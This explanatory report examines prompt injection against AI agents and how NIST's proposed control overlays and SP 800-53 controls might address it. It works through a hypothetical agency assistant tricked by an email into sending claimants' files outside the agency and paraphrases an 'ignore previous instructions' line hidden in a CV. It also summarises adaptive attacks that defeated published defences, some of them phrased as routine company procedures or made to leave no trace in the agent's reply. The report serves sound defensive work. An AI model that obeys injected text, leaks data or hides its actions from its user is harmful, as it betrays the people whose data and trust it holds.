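# Prompt injection in NIST's proposed security control overlays for AI agents

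## What is a control overlay, and what is prompt injection?

Prompt injection is an attack on software built around a large language model. The attacker writes text that the model follows as if it were an instruction. A control overlay is a set of security safeguards selected and adapted for one kind of technology, such as industrial control systems or cloud services. In August 2025, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) proposed a series of overlays for AI systems. Some of them would cover agents, which are systems in which a language model chooses and carries out actions through tools with limited supervision.

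An overlay draws its parts from a larger catalogue of controls, and what it can and cannot do follows from how that catalogue works.

### The catalogue and its controls

The catalogue is NIST's Special Publication 800-53 (SP 800-53), *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations*. NIST published the fifth revision in September 2020 and has amended it since, adding one control and two smaller items in August 2025. Federal law and White House budget office policy require US federal agencies to use the controls for their information systems, except national security systems, which follow separate rules. States and private companies can choose to use them.

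In NIST's terms, a requirement is an obligation or a need for protection, which can come from a statute, a policy or an organization's own risk assessment. A control is a safeguard that the organization puts in place to meet a requirement. For instance, an organization required to keep benefit records confidential might limit which staff accounts can open them. NIST's catalogue has 20 families of controls, each with a two-letter code, such as AC for Access Control, SC for System and Communications Protection, and SI for System and Information Integrity.

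NIST uses the control AU-4 to show how all its controls are structured. The base control requires an organization to set aside enough storage for its audit records. The organization defines "enough" by filling in a blank, called a parameter, with its own retention requirements. Some parameters accept any value (NIST calls these assignments), while others offer a fixed list to choose from (selections). The chosen value becomes part of the control, and assessors judge the system against the completed text. Two agencies can therefore satisfy AU-4 at very different strengths, for example by specifying thirty days of records or seven years.

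The discussion follows the control statement. It explains the control's purpose and often gives examples. Organizations can use it as needed, but it sets no requirements, so a warning about prompt injection placed there would inform implementers without binding them. The entry also lists related controls and outside references, and it may include control enhancements, which add to the base control or strengthen it. For example, AU-4(1) has the organization move its audit records to a separate system at an interval it chooses. An organization can adopt an enhancement only together with its base control. The number in brackets identifies the enhancement and does not indicate its strength.

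### From baseline to overlay

No organization applies the whole catalogue. In a companion volume, SP 800-53B, NIST defines three starting sets of controls, called baselines, for low-, moderate- and high-impact systems. To choose one, an agency separately rates the harm that would follow from a loss of confidentiality, integrity or availability as low, moderate or high. The highest of the three ratings becomes the impact level of the whole system, a rule known as the high water mark. NIST reasons that the three properties depend on one another, so a compromise of one usually affects the others.

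NIST states the assumptions behind the baselines, including that systems have several users, are connected to networks, and hold some information that is off limits to some authorized users. NIST also lists conditions that the baselines don't address, including insider threats, advanced persistent threats (capable attackers who work at a target over a long period) and communication between different security domains. An organization that faces one of these will probably need more controls. Neither list includes a component that may follow instructions in the material it processes, which is unsurprising because the baselines date from 2020 and the term "prompt injection" from 2022.

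Organizations then adapt the baseline to their circumstances, which NIST calls tailoring. They can inherit a "common" control that another part of the organization already runs for everyone. They can leave out a control that has nothing to act on, such as a rule for wireless networks in a system without any. If they cannot carry out a control, they can substitute a compensating control that gives comparable protection. For example, a small office without enough staff to separate duties might audit more often. Tailoring also includes setting the parameters, adding controls from the rest of the catalogue to meet a specific threat, and recording implementation details.

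Organizations may not remove controls arbitrarily or remove any that law or policy requires. They must account for every control in the baseline, record their reasons for each one they drop, and get the responsible officials to approve those reasons. NIST also cautions organizations against changing a base control's intent or rewriting its language when they add implementation detail.

When many organizations run the same kind of technology, specialists can do much of this work once and publish the result as an overlay. An overlay can add, modify or remove controls, and it can set parameter values that a whole community accepts. It can also adapt the discussion text to the technology, recommend compensating controls and extend what a control covers. It can refine a baseline or be independent of one. NIST recommends overlays where a technology departs from the baselines' assumptions or where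 a particular threat needs specific controls, and an agent exposed to prompt injection arguably meets both conditions. Because an overlay is written for a class of systems, an agency that adopts one may still have to tailor it to its own system.

NIST's *COSAiS Use Cases* (Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems) lists single agents and groups of agents as separate use cases for the proposed overlays, which advise organizations on fitting NIST's control catalogue to AI. NIST describes the overlays as a starting point that organizations are free to ignore. Federal agencies must follow the catalogue, but NIST itself does not require them to follow the overlays.

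### From controls to permission to operate

Choosing controls is one step in the Risk Management Framework, which federal policy requires agencies to follow. NIST's *Risk Management Framework for Information Systems and Organizations* (2018) is the full guide, and NIST's *About the Risk Management Framework (RMF)* (2016) summarizes the seven steps. The organization prepares, categorizes the system by impact, selects controls and implements them. Assessors check whether the controls are in place, work as intended and produce the desired results. A senior official then decides whether to authorize the system, and once it is running, the organization keeps monitoring the controls and the risks.

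The authorization step is meant to make a named person accountable. According to NIST's *Risk Management Framework (RMF)* (2016), the authorizing official receives a package containing an executive summary, the system's security and privacy plan, the assessment reports and a plan of action with milestones, and then approves or denies the authorization. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services, the federal health insurance agency, gives this role to its chief information officer.

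NIST's SP 800-53B treats authorizing a system and accepting its risk as the same decision. The official considers how well the controls together provide the protection the organization needs, and the failure of a single control does not necessarily prevent approval. An official may approve a system with a known weakness if the organization can tolerate the residual risk, which is the risk that remains once the controls are in place. This is important for prompt injection because it has no complete fix.

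### How prompt injection works

An application built on a language model usually combines the developer's instructions with the material the task concerns and gives the model both as a single text. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, argues that current models enforce no firm boundary between the instructions and the untrusted material. The vulnerability, in this account, comes from developers treating the model's response as though such a boundary existed. A model predicts the next token (a word or a fragment of one) from all the text so far, whether it came from the developer or from an attached document.

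His example is a recruitment tool. The developer instructs the model to score whether a CV meets a job's requirements, and the application attaches each candidate's CV. One candidate has hidden a line in their CV telling the model to ignore its previous instructions and approve the CV for interview. If the model obeys, text that the developer meant as data has worked as a command.

Prompt injection resembles a familiar database attack called SQL injection, in which an attacker types a fragment of the query language SQL into a web form and the database runs it. Parameterised queries reliably prevent this. The developer fixes the command in advance and supplies the user's input separately, so the database never interprets the input as a command. David C doubts that prompt injection will ever have an equivalent remedy. Developers can mark part of a prompt as data and train models to treat it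 that way, but the underlying technology does not itself distinguish data from instructions.

Prompt injection is direct when the attacker types the text into the system as its user, and indirect when the text arrives inside something the model reads for its task, such as a web page, an email or a document. In an indirect injection, the user may be innocent, and the attacker needs no access to the system. *Generative AI Models* (2024) notes that an indirect injection can override the user's request as well as the developer's instructions. The injected text may be invisible to people, for example when an attacker writes it in special Unicode characters that software processes but does not display.

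Greshake, Endres and Abdelnabi (2023) drew attention to indirect prompt injection in *Not what you've signed up for*, when people usually assumed that the user did the prompting. They planted instructions in data that applications were likely to retrieve, and showed working attacks on Microsoft's Bing chat, code-completion engines and their own test applications. They catalogued impacts including data theft and "worming", in which an injected instruction spreads from one system to the next.

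The term "prompt injection" does not cover every attack on an agent. In August 2026, Willison (2026), who writes about language models on his blog, accepted a reader's correction that an attack that had led a coding agent to start malware was not prompt injection in the classic sense. The model had never followed malicious instructions from the website involved. Willison thought the case was closer to an attack on the agent's environment. A safeguard against injected instructions could miss such an attack.

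### Why tools raise the stakes

If a prompt injection succeeds against a chatbot, the chatbot gives a bad answer that a person may notice before acting on it, but an agent has no such pause built in. *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), from NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), describes an agent system as at least one generative model together with "scaffolding", the software that equips the model with tools. The model produces a request to use a tool, for example to search a database or send a message, and the scaffolding carries it out. CAISI limited its inquiry to systems that can make lasting changes outside themselves and named indirect prompt injection among their risks.

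David C suggests estimating the potential harm by assuming that the attacker has direct access to every tool the model can call, then asking what the worst outcome would be. By this measure, an injected sentence that is a nuisance in a system that can only summarize documents is a serious breach in one that can also send them.

He wants developers to think of the model as a "confused deputy", an older computer security term for a program that someone with less authority tricks into using its authority for them. For example, a print service may be able to open every file on a shared computer. If a user who isn't allowed to read the payroll file asks the service to print it, the service prints it because it checks its own permissions instead of the user's. The usual fix is to have the service check whether the user is allowed to read the file.

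That fix depends on the service being able to identify who is making a request. A model reading an email receives the developer's instructions and a stranger's instructions in the same stream of text, and it may follow the stranger's without any sign that they came from someone else. For this reason David C calls language models "inherently confusable". He thinks developers can reduce the likelihood and impact of an attack, but that a language model may be unsuitable for a use that cannot tolerate the remaining risk.

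### An invented example: the agency assistant

Suppose that a federal benefits agency runs an assistant built on a language model. The assistant reads email from the public, searches 40,000 case files and sends replies. When a claimant writes to ask why a payment is late, the assistant searches for the claimant's file, finds that a form is missing and explains in a reply what to do.

Then another email arrives with a similar question about a late payment, but further down it contains instructions for the assistant to retrieve other claimants' files and send them to an address outside the agency. The scaffolding places the email after the agency's own instructions and passes everything to the model. If the model follows the added instructions, it requests a search, receives the files and requests a message that sends them to the outside address. Each step looks like normal work because the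 agency gave the assistant permission to search and to send. The sender has no account at the agency and could not have opened the files directly, so the assistant is the confused deputy. The injection is indirect because the attacker's text came in as material for the task.

Before switching this system on, the agency would have put it through the process above. It might have rated confidentiality as moderate, because the files hold personal information, and integrity as low, because the assistant cannot alter them. With availability also low, the high water mark makes it a moderate-impact system. The agency might then look for controls to relax. NIST lists SI-10, the control on validating input, among those that support only integrity, and such controls are candidates for downgrading or removal where the integrity rating is low. A risk assessment has to support the change, and the change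 must not weaken the protection of security-relevant information. An assessor who had never heard of prompt injection could easily think both conditions were met. But in this system, a failure to deal with hostile input would disclose other people's files, which is a loss of confidentiality, regardless of how much SI-10 could do to stop a well-worded email.

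## What has NIST published, and how does it tailor a control?

NIST has published no overlay for AI agents, even in draft. On December 2, 2026, NIST's project page, *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS*, listed no draft of any overlay in the series, so the agent overlay's controls are unknown. People who follow the project's Slack channel may have seen more, since NIST said it would discuss working drafts there.

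The closest available preview of the agent overlays is NIST's outline of its overlay for predictive AI, which covers systems that use past data to forecast outcomes or classify cases. The outline's eleven sample entries show how NIST adapts a general control to an AI system.

### The record so far

NIST (2025) released a concept paper for the overlays on August 14, 2025. It proposed five use cases: generative AI, predictive AI, single agents, groups of agents, and the work of AI developers. NIST's reason for the project, as quoted by the trade publication MeriTalk, is that AI systems are mostly software but bring "different security challenges and risks than traditional software".

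NIST describes the multi-agent use case as differing from the single-agent one in that several agents coordinate their actions. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Publishes Guide for AI Security Control Overlays* reported one of the concept paper's examples, an "enterprise copilot" that helps staff with tasks such as creating calendar entries. This agent could be open to indirect prompt injection, because calendars usually accept invitations containing text written by outsiders.

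Two NIST staff members explained the method in a September 2025 webinar. Their slides, *Learn about the New NIST SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Securing AI* (Pillitteri and Vassilev, 2025), list prompt injection and indirect prompt injection among the risks of generative AI. But their worked example of choosing controls uses a different risk from the list, model poisoning.

The outline for predictive AI followed in January 2026, in time for a workshop on January 14. In it, NIST (2026) listed five planned reports and their release order. NIST Interagency Report (NISTIR) 8605 will explain the method. Volume 8605A will cover predictive AI, 8605B generative AI and 8605C developers. The last volume, 8605D, will cover agents, combining the single-agent and multi-agent use cases.

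NIST's publication dates have slipped. NIST first aimed to issue a public draft early in fiscal year 2026, which began in October 2025. In its January outline, it moved the first two reports to the third quarter of that fiscal year (April to June 2026) and said it would finish the series in 2027 if it had the resources. In May, Victoria Pillitteri, who manages NIST's security engineering and risk management group, expected the predictive draft that summer and the agent draft in late summer or early fall, according to Washington Technology's *NIST aims for summer release of AI cyber guidelines* (2026). The article gives no date for the generative volume, so NIST may have moved the agent volume earlier in the series. By December the project page showed neither draft.

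On October 20, 2026, NIST renamed the project from Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems (COSAiS) to Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems (COSIS). An executive order of September 29 had directed federal departments and agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" and "AI" with "super intelligence" and "SI". ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* reported that the order applies to official communications and non-statutory documents. NIST left its earlier documents unaltered, and only the terminology changed in the five use cases. "SI" now has two meanings in the project, because it is also the catalogue's code for System and Information Integrity.

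### From a use case to a set of controls

NIST expects the controls for AI systems to be largely similar to those for any other software. It therefore assumes that an organization already has a security program, and it looks for what the AI system adds. The September slides divide this method into four steps: choose a use case, assess its risks, select and tailor controls, and look for gaps.

A use case has to be specific enough to show how an attacker could reach the system. In the webinar's generative example, employees use a language model to summarize documents or analyze data. The model runs on the organization's equipment or at a third party. It uses retrieval-augmented generation, in which the application looks up relevant text and adds it to the prompt. The text may come from internal files, the web or both. Its source greatly affects the risk of indirect prompt injection, because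 anyone can publish a web page, while planting text in an internal file usually requires some access.

For predictive AI, NIST reduced the concept paper's four cases to two. In one, a model reads sensor data, predicts equipment failures and automatically creates maintenance work orders. In the other, a model scans applicants' résumés, predicts which candidates will succeed and automates the first round of screening.

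The second step is to assess risk by considering the threat, vulnerability, likelihood and impact, and what is unique to the use case. Pillitteri and Vassilev listed thirteen risks for generative AI, including the two forms of prompt injection, data poisoning, the extraction of prompts and the compromise of connected resources. The compromise of connected resources is close to what happens when an attacker takes over an agent's tools. The slides don't rate any of the risks.

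NIST uses its own taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, AI 100-2e2025, to keep the names of attacks consistent. The taxonomy gives each attack an identifier, such as NISTAML.018 for direct prompt injection and NISTAML.015 for indirect prompt injection. Each overlay entry cites the identifiers of the relevant attacks, so a reader can search an overlay for an attack and find the controls NIST has matched to it.

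The next step is to select controls. The webinar used the example of model poisoning, which means deliberately corrupting a model so that it behaves incorrectly or contains a hidden backdoor. Pillitteri and Vassilev matched it to controls including least privilege (AC-6), configuration change control (CM-3), integrity checks on software and information (SI-7(1)) and supply chain controls (SR-3). They called the example notional, and their list ends in an ellipsis.

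These controls make sense for poisoning because the attacker has to change the model or the data that shapes it. An organization can restrict who may change the model file, record its approved state and check later that the file still matches. A prompt injection leaves the file untouched, so the approved model can pass every integrity check and still follow an injected instruction in an email. Some of the listed controls could still help, since least privilege limits what a compromised agent can do, but the example doesn't show how NIST would choose controls for prompt injection.

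### The assumed baseline

NIST can keep the overlay short only if it knows what the organization already has in place. In September, NIST assumed that the organization had a working security program, had selected and implemented controls, and had a process for assessing and monitoring them. In the January outline, NIST went further and assumed that the AI system is moderate-impact and that the organization has implemented the whole moderate baseline from SP 800-53B.

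NIST said in the outline that it would revisit this assumption, and it asked for alternatives. In the slides for its January workshop, *Cyber AI Profile Workshop* (2026), NIST asked participants whether the baseline adequately captures the risks of AI systems and where it might miss new ones. By May, the list of assumptions in NIST's *Cyber AI Profile COI Working Sessions* (2026) no longer mentioned the moderate baseline. The list kept the three assumptions from September and added that organizations have used, or at least know, the Risk Management Framework and the catalogue. A slide is weak evidence that NIST has dropped the assumption, but NIST had evidently not settled the question.

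The benefits agency's email assistant was a moderate-impact system, but its low integrity rating made SI-10, the control on validating input, a candidate for removal. If the agency had removed SI-10 with the required reasons and approvals, it would still have described the system as moderate-impact with a tailored baseline. An overlay that assumed the full baseline could then rely on a control that the system no longer had. NIST could avoid this by naming the controls that an overlay depends on, and SI-10 is among the further candidates for the predictive overlay.

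### Looking for gaps

In the last step, as the September slides describe it, the organization identifies where its existing controls address the AI-specific risks and where they don't. The slides also note that an organization doesn't apply every control to every component. For example, an agency might log all activity on its mail server but keep no record of which tools its assistant called.

NIST has developed this step least. The January slides appear to mark it "TBD" for the predictive overlay. In September and January, the step was to compare an organization's existing controls with the controls for securing AI systems. In the May slides, it is to compare existing controls with the identified risks instead.

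The later wording is better for prompt injection. Comparing one set of controls with another can identify only controls that someone has already listed, but comparing controls with risks can also reveal a risk that no control fully covers. An organization might have every control in the overlay and still have an assistant that sometimes follows injected instructions, and the assessment should record that risk.

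### One entry in full

NIST proposes the same template for every control in the series. The entry for RA-5, on scanning systems for vulnerabilities, uses most of it:

| Part of the template | What the RA-5 entry contains |
|---|---|
| Control | RA-5, Vulnerability Monitoring and Scanning |
| Selected in the moderate baseline? | Yes |
| Phase of the AI life cycle | Continuous (the other options are model training, deployment and maintenance) |
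| Assumptions | The organization can build on its existing scanning processes and tools |
| Parameter: how often to scan | At deployment, after significant changes to the model or pipeline, and at intervals the organization sets from its risk assessment |
| Discussion | Predictive AI has a different attack surface from ordinary IT, so organizations should consider machine learning frameworks, frequently updated libraries, computing resources and model artifacts |
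| Attacks in NIST's taxonomy | NISTAML.024 and NISTAML.026 |

The template also has room for changes to the control's own language, suggestions of related controls and extra references. RA-5 uses none of these.

The parameter is the part that creates a requirement. The catalogue leaves the scanning frequency blank, and the overlay proposes a value for it. An organization that adopts the value must scan when it deploys the system, when it significantly changes the model or pipeline, and at a regular interval that it sets itself. One organization could scan weekly and another yearly. RA-5 has other blanks, including how quickly the organization must fix what it finds, and NIST proposes no values for those.

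This wording is hard to apply to an agent. Suppose the benefits agency gives its assistant a new tool for changing a claimant's bank details. The model and the software that feeds it stay the same, but a successful injection could now redirect payments. It's unclear whether the new tool counts as a significant "pipeline" change. An agent version of the entry could settle this by naming changes to tools and permissions. A scan would still be of limited use, because scanners mostly look for known flaws in software and settings, and the assistant's tendency to follow instructions in an email isn't that kind of flaw.

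### What the eleven entries change

NIST's summary table for the outline has columns for tailoring a control's requirement, parameters and discussion. All eleven entries add discussion text. Only RA-5 sets a parameter, and no entry changes a requirement.

| Control | In the moderate baseline? | What NIST tailored | Attacks cited (NISTAML) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AC-6, Least Privilege | Yes | Discussion | .011, .013 |
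| CM-2, Baseline Configuration | Yes | Discussion | .024, .026 |
| CM-4, Impact Analyses | Yes | Discussion | .022 |
| RA-5, Vulnerability Monitoring and Scanning | Yes | Discussion and one parameter | .024, .026 |
| SA-11(2), Threat Modeling and Vulnerability Analyses | No | Discussion | .013, .022, .05, .051 |
| SA-15(1), Quality Metrics | No | Discussion | .022 |
| SA-15(8), Reuse of Threat and Vulnerability Information | No | Discussion | .022 |
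| SC-5(3), Detection and Monitoring (of denial of service) | No | Discussion | .031 |
| SC-7(10), Prevent Exfiltration | No | Discussion | .03, .031, .032, .033, .034 |
| SI-3(8), Detect Unauthorized Commands | No | Discussion | .026 |
| SI-4(2), Automated Tools and Mechanisms for Real-Time Analysis | Yes | Discussion | .031 |

Discussion text guides implementers but does not bind them. Five of the eleven controls are already in the moderate baseline, and for four of those the overlay offers only advice. For example, an organization that already meets CM-4 would read that a small configuration change can greatly alter a predictive model's behavior, and that its impact analysis should cover machine learning libraries and data pipelines. This advice is useful, and a good assessor might ask about it, but it does not change the wording of the requirement that the assessor checks the system against.

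The moderate baseline doesn't include the other six controls, so an organization that chooses to adopt the overlay would take on their requirements as already written in the catalogue. SA-11(2), for instance, would require it to have developers carry out threat modeling and vulnerability analysis. In these samples, most of the overlay's new requirements come from NIST's choice of controls, and the tailoring mainly explains those controls.

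All six are control enhancements, which an organization can adopt only together with their base controls. None of those base controls has a worked entry, although NIST lists two of them, SC-5 and SI-3, among the further candidates. Where the overlay includes an enhancement without its base control, NIST assumes in the outline that the organization has already implemented the base control in its underlying IT system, so the overlay depends on the baseline here too. SA-11, the base control for the threat-modeling enhancement, is in the moderate baseline but not the low one. If NIST does stop assuming the moderate baseline, it will have to list more of the base controls or tell organizations to check for them.

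A few sentences in the discussion text read like requirements. Under SA-15(1), NIST writes that models "are not expected to be deployed" unless they meet the organization's quality metrics. Because this is discussion text, an organization can still deploy a model that misses its metrics, unless the organization or its authorizing official has made the rule binding. The template allows NIST to move such sentences into the control language, and this one could then stop a launch.

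None of the eleven entries cites either identifier for prompt injection. The omission is partly justified, because a predictive model that turns sensor readings into a probability of failure has no instructions to follow. The relevant attacks are those that corrupt its training, mislead its predictions or extract information from it. The résumé case is less clear, since David C's example of a hidden instruction also involved a CV. If an employer builds its screening tool on a language model, a hidden instruction in a résumé becomes a prompt injection, and an overlay written for predictive AI would not have prepared the employer for it. The closest entry is SI-3(8), where NIST suggests checking incoming data for system commands, much as software checks for SQL injection.

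NIST chose the eleven entries to show reviewers the proposed level of detail and said that its list of controls was incomplete, so the entries are not a statistical sample. They do show that NIST was willing at this stage to tailor controls mostly through explanation. A later draft could set many more parameters.

### The absence of AC-4

The outline omits AC-4, information flow enforcement, which bears directly on a hijacked agent. AC-4 requires a system to enforce the organization's rules on where information may go, within the system and between connected systems. For the benefits agency, such a rule might stop the assistant from sending case files to an outside address, even if an email persuaded it to try. AC-4 is not among the eleven worked entries or the 48 further controls and enhancements that NIST listed as candidates for the predictive overlay.

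AC-4 belongs to the moderate baseline, but an assumption that baseline controls are already in place cannot by itself explain why NIST did not list it. Five of the eleven worked controls also belong to that baseline, and NIST marks them as such. The list of candidates also contains baseline controls, among them AC-3 (access enforcement), SI-4 (system monitoring) and SI-10.

The assumption softens the effect. Under the January method, an organization would still have to implement AC-4 because the baseline contains it, but it would get no advice on applying the control to an AI system. That advice matters because AC-4 leaves the organization to define its own flow policies. An agency could write sensible rules for traffic between its networks, satisfy the control and never consider which information its assistant may pass from one tool to another. If NIST no longer assumes the moderate baseline,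 an organization that starts from the low baseline would not have AC-4 at all.

NIST more likely left AC-4 out because of the kind of system the outline covers. In the maintenance case, data follows a route that engineers fixed in advance, from the sensors to the model and then to a work order. NIST started from the attacks on such a system, which mainly involve its training data, its configuration and what its outputs reveal. An agent chooses its next tool while it is running, based partly on text it has just read, so the route itself is open to attack. NIST hasn't given a reason for the omission, which may just be a gap in an unfinished list. It is poor evidence that the agent overlay will also omit the control, which would be much harder to justify.

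### What carries over to agents

The method will probably carry over to the agent overlays, since NIST plans a single methodology volume for the whole series. The template probably will too, though comments could change it. Each agent entry would then include the control's name, whether it is in the baseline, the assumptions and tailoring, and citations to attacks in the taxonomy. For prompt injection, readers of the draft will be able to look up NISTAML.015 and see whether NIST has matched it to controls that try to detect injected text, controls that limit the harm, or both.

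NIST says that each overlay will have its own set of controls, chosen for the risks of that type of AI, and that an organization using several types can apply several overlays together. An agent built on a language model is also a generative system, so its owner may need both 8605B and 8605D. NIST might put most of its advice on prompt injection in the generative volume, where the webinar first listed the risk, and keep the agent volume for tools and permissions. If the agent volume comes out first, it will have to cover prompt injection itself or leave early users without that advice.

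Some of the template will need adjusting for agents. Its life-cycle phases cover training, deploying and maintaining a model. An agent also includes tools, stored credentials and the scaffolding that connects them, and any of these can change while the model stays the same. The predictive outline begins to account for agents in its AC-6 entry, which counts them among the non-human identities whose access an organization should limit.

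NIST already knows a good deal about the threat. At the January workshop where its overlay team presented the predictive outline, CAISI described its own tests of how easily indirect prompt injection hijacks agents. CAISI had also reported security flaws to three leading US AI companies, which fixed them. Its request for information on agent security drew more than 500 responses, which will inform the agent overlay, according to the May slides.

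In the January outline, NIST asked reviewers to point out gaps, including where it could add controls that SP 800-53 does not yet contain. Depending on the responses, the agent overlay could include a new control written for injected instructions, alongside existing controls with new discussion text.

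## Can input checks stop injected instructions?

Input checks can stop many injected instructions, but nobody has demonstrated one that stops them all. An organization can strip hidden characters from incoming email, filter out text that looks like an attack, and choose a model trained to resist injection. These measures lower the attack success rate, sometimes to a small fraction of what it was, but attackers who study a defence and keep trying still tend to get through.

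NIST's catalogue already has controls for inspecting input, and NIST listed several of them for the predictive overlay. These controls were written for software whose valid input can be described in advance, but much of an agent's input is ordinary prose, often from strangers.

### The input controls in the catalogue

The main control is SI-10, which covers input validation. The organization names the inputs to check, and the system has to check that they are valid. In the discussion text, NIST describes checks on character set, length, numerical range and permitted values. For example, if a form field takes numbers from 1 to 100, the system should reject 387.

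| Control | What it requires | In the moderate baseline? | In the predictive outline |
|---|---|---|---|
| SI-10, Information Input Validation | Check the validity of the inputs the organization names | Yes | Candidate |
| SI-10(3), Predictable Behavior | Verify that the system behaves in a predictable, documented way when it receives invalid input | No | Candidate |
| SI-10(5), Restrict Inputs to Trusted Sources and Approved Formats | Accept inputs only from the sources, or in the formats, that the organization names | No | Candidate |
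| SI-10(6), Injection Prevention | Prevent untrusted data injections | No | Not listed |
| SI-3(8), Detect Unauthorized Commands | Detect the operating system commands that the organization names as unauthorized, then warn, log or block | No | Worked entry |

SI-10 would give the benefits agency's email assistant some protection. The agency could limit message length, refuse unusual attachments and remove invisible Unicode characters. But the body of an email has no format to check. A claimant who asks the agency to send her file to a new address and an attacker who asks for somebody else's file have both written valid emails. To tell them apart, the agency has to know who is entitled to which file, and it can't determine that from the wording of the email.

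The parameter in SI-10 also leaves a gap because each agency chooses which inputs to check. An agency could check the fields on its web forms thoroughly and omit the text that reaches the model. An agent overlay could close this gap by setting the parameter to include emails, retrieved documents and tool results.

SI-10(5) suits a system with a short list of known sources. A factory can accept readings only from its own sensors, but a benefits agency has to accept mail from the public. Even an agent that reads only internal documents may encounter text that an employee copied from a web page.

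Judging by its name, SI-10(6) is the closest match to prompt injection. The catalogue's discussion text says it can be met with a parameterized interface, which keeps data separate from code, or with output escaping, which marks characters so that an interpreter won't treat them as code. Both work only if the receiving program follows a fixed grammar, which a language model doesn't, but they remain useful between the model and its tools. If the assistant writes its own database queries, a parameterized interface stops the text it supplies from changing a query's structure, but doesn't stop a well-formed query for the wrong person's file.

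Unlike the others, SI-3(8) in the catalogue concerns commands that reach the kernel, the core of the operating system. It could catch a hijacked coding agent trying to run a forbidden command. The benefits assistant would never trigger it, because searching files and sending email are its authorized functions. In the predictive outline, NIST's added discussion focuses on incoming data, but the requirement itself is unchanged and still concerns operating system commands.

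### Where the SQL comparison breaks down

In that discussion text, NIST suggests parsing incoming data for system commands "much in the way that SQL injection attacks are identified". This is reasonable advice for predictive AI, because a sensor reading should not contain an operating system command, and such commands have a recognizable syntax. NIST adds that a command is worth detecting even if it cannot run, because the attacker may use the system's response to refine the next attempt.

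The comparison with SQL injection is misleading for an agent, because an injected instruction needs no special syntax. It also leaves out that developers brought SQL injection under control mainly by removing the need to recognize an attack.

Suppose a website looks up claimants by surname, and its developer builds each query by pasting whatever the visitor typed between two quotation marks. If the visitor types a quotation mark, the database treats it as the end of the surname and the rest as part of the command. A visitor could then add a condition that is always true and receive every record in the table.

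With a parameterized query, the developer sends the database a template such as `SELECT * FROM claims WHERE surname = ?`. The database works out the structure of the command from the template, then receives the surname separately and puts it in place of the question mark. Because the structure is already fixed, the database treats any quotation marks or SQL keywords in the surname as part of the name to search for, and the developer doesn't have to anticipate any attack.

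A language model receives the developer's instructions and a stranger's email as one text, with no earlier stage that fixes which parts are instructions and which are data. A developer can put markers around the email, but the markers are also tokens in that text. Whether the model treats the marked text as data depends on its training, and a cleverly worded email can override that training.

This is why David C, writing for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025, called the comparison dangerous. He is wary of filters that block known bad phrases, because an attacker can reword an instruction in endless ways.

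By David C's account, SQL injection peaked around 2010, after many websites had come to depend on databases without protecting themselves. Defaults improved after a decade of breaches. He warns that a similar wave of breaches may follow if developers build generative AI into most applications without planning for prompt injection.

### Defences against attackers who adapt

Tests that use old attacks can be misleading, as NIST's own AI center, CAISI, showed in January 2025. Its *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* described tests of an agent running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then among the models most resistant to hijacking. CAISI used AgentDojo, an open-source framework from ETH Zurich in which an agent does office, travel, messaging and banking tasks with simulated tools. In each scenario, the agent has a legitimate task but encounters data containing a malicious one. The attack succeeds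 if the agent completes the malicious task.

The strongest attack already in the framework succeeded 11% of the time. CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute then developed new attacks for this model, using a random sample of the office tasks, and tested them on office tasks they had set aside. The best new attack succeeded 81% of the time. The attacks also worked in the other three settings, so an attacker may not need detailed knowledge of the target system. The model is now old and the percentages are weak evidence about current models, but the gap between them explains why later researchers insist on adaptive testing.

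Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, applied the same idea to twelve published defences. The team included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Most of the defences target prompt injection, but some target jailbreaks, in which users try to get forbidden output for themselves. The automated attacks run in a loop in which a program proposes an attack, scores how close it came to succeeding, keeps the promising versions and varies them. The team also ran a competition in which more than 500 people attacked the defences by hand.

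| Defence against prompt injection | How it works | Success of the adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting; Prompt Sandwiching | Mark the trusted text, or repeat the user's request after the untrusted text | Above 95% for both |
| StruQ | Trains the model on examples of attacks | Every case tested |
| Meta SecAlign | Trains the model on examples of attacks | 96% |
| Protect AI Detector; PromptGuard; Model Armor | A separate model classifies text as safe or unsafe | Above 90% for each |
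| PIGuard | A separate model classifies text as safe or unsafe | 71% |
| MELON | Runs the agent a second time without the user's request and compares its tool calls | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows the design |

Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching let through as little as 1% of the fixed attacks that come with AgentDojo, and Meta SecAlign's developers reported 2%. An assessor who saw only those results would have had good reason to approve the defences.

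The filters failed because many of the successful injections did not look hostile, which is a problem for any control on input. They presented the malicious action as a routine company procedure, or as something the agent had to do before it could finish the user's task. A filter strict enough to block such text would also block much legitimate business mail. At the benefits agency, some claimants' questions would never reach anyone.

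These results apply to a determined attacker with plenty of resources. Nasr and colleagues did not tightly limit computing power, and their attack on the filters used each filter's confidence score, which an outsider sending emails would not normally see. They tested different defences in different ways, so the percentages can't be used to rank the defences. The human competitors had less information, but they collectively succeeded in every scenario in a selected subset, while the automated search succeeded in 69% of them.

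### A competition against thirteen models

The security firm Gray Swan ran a large public competition in which people attacked the models themselves. The UK AI Security Institute and several AI developers sponsored it, and CAISI helped with the analysis. After removing duplicates, Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) counted 271,588 attempts by 464 participants in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* Of these, 8,648 succeeded, or about 3.2%. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* stressed that participants successfully attacked all thirteen models at least once.

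Participants wrote text for one place that an attacker could plausibly control, such as an email, a product review or a comment in a code repository. The action they tried to trigger was always close to the agent's existing task. For instance, they might have to make an agent that was sorting email mark a message about a contract deadline as read, so that the user missed it. In most scenarios, the attack also had to leave no trace in the agent's final reply to the user.

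Attack success rates ranged from 0.5% against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. Participants successfully attacked Gemini in all 37 scenarios that counted towards the results, and Opus in 13. Agents that used tools such as email and shopping services were the most vulnerable, at 4.8%, compared with 3.1% for agents operating a computer screen and 2.5% for coding agents. A model's general ability, measured by a hard science test, was only weakly correlated with the success rate of attacks against it, and the correlation was not statistically significant.

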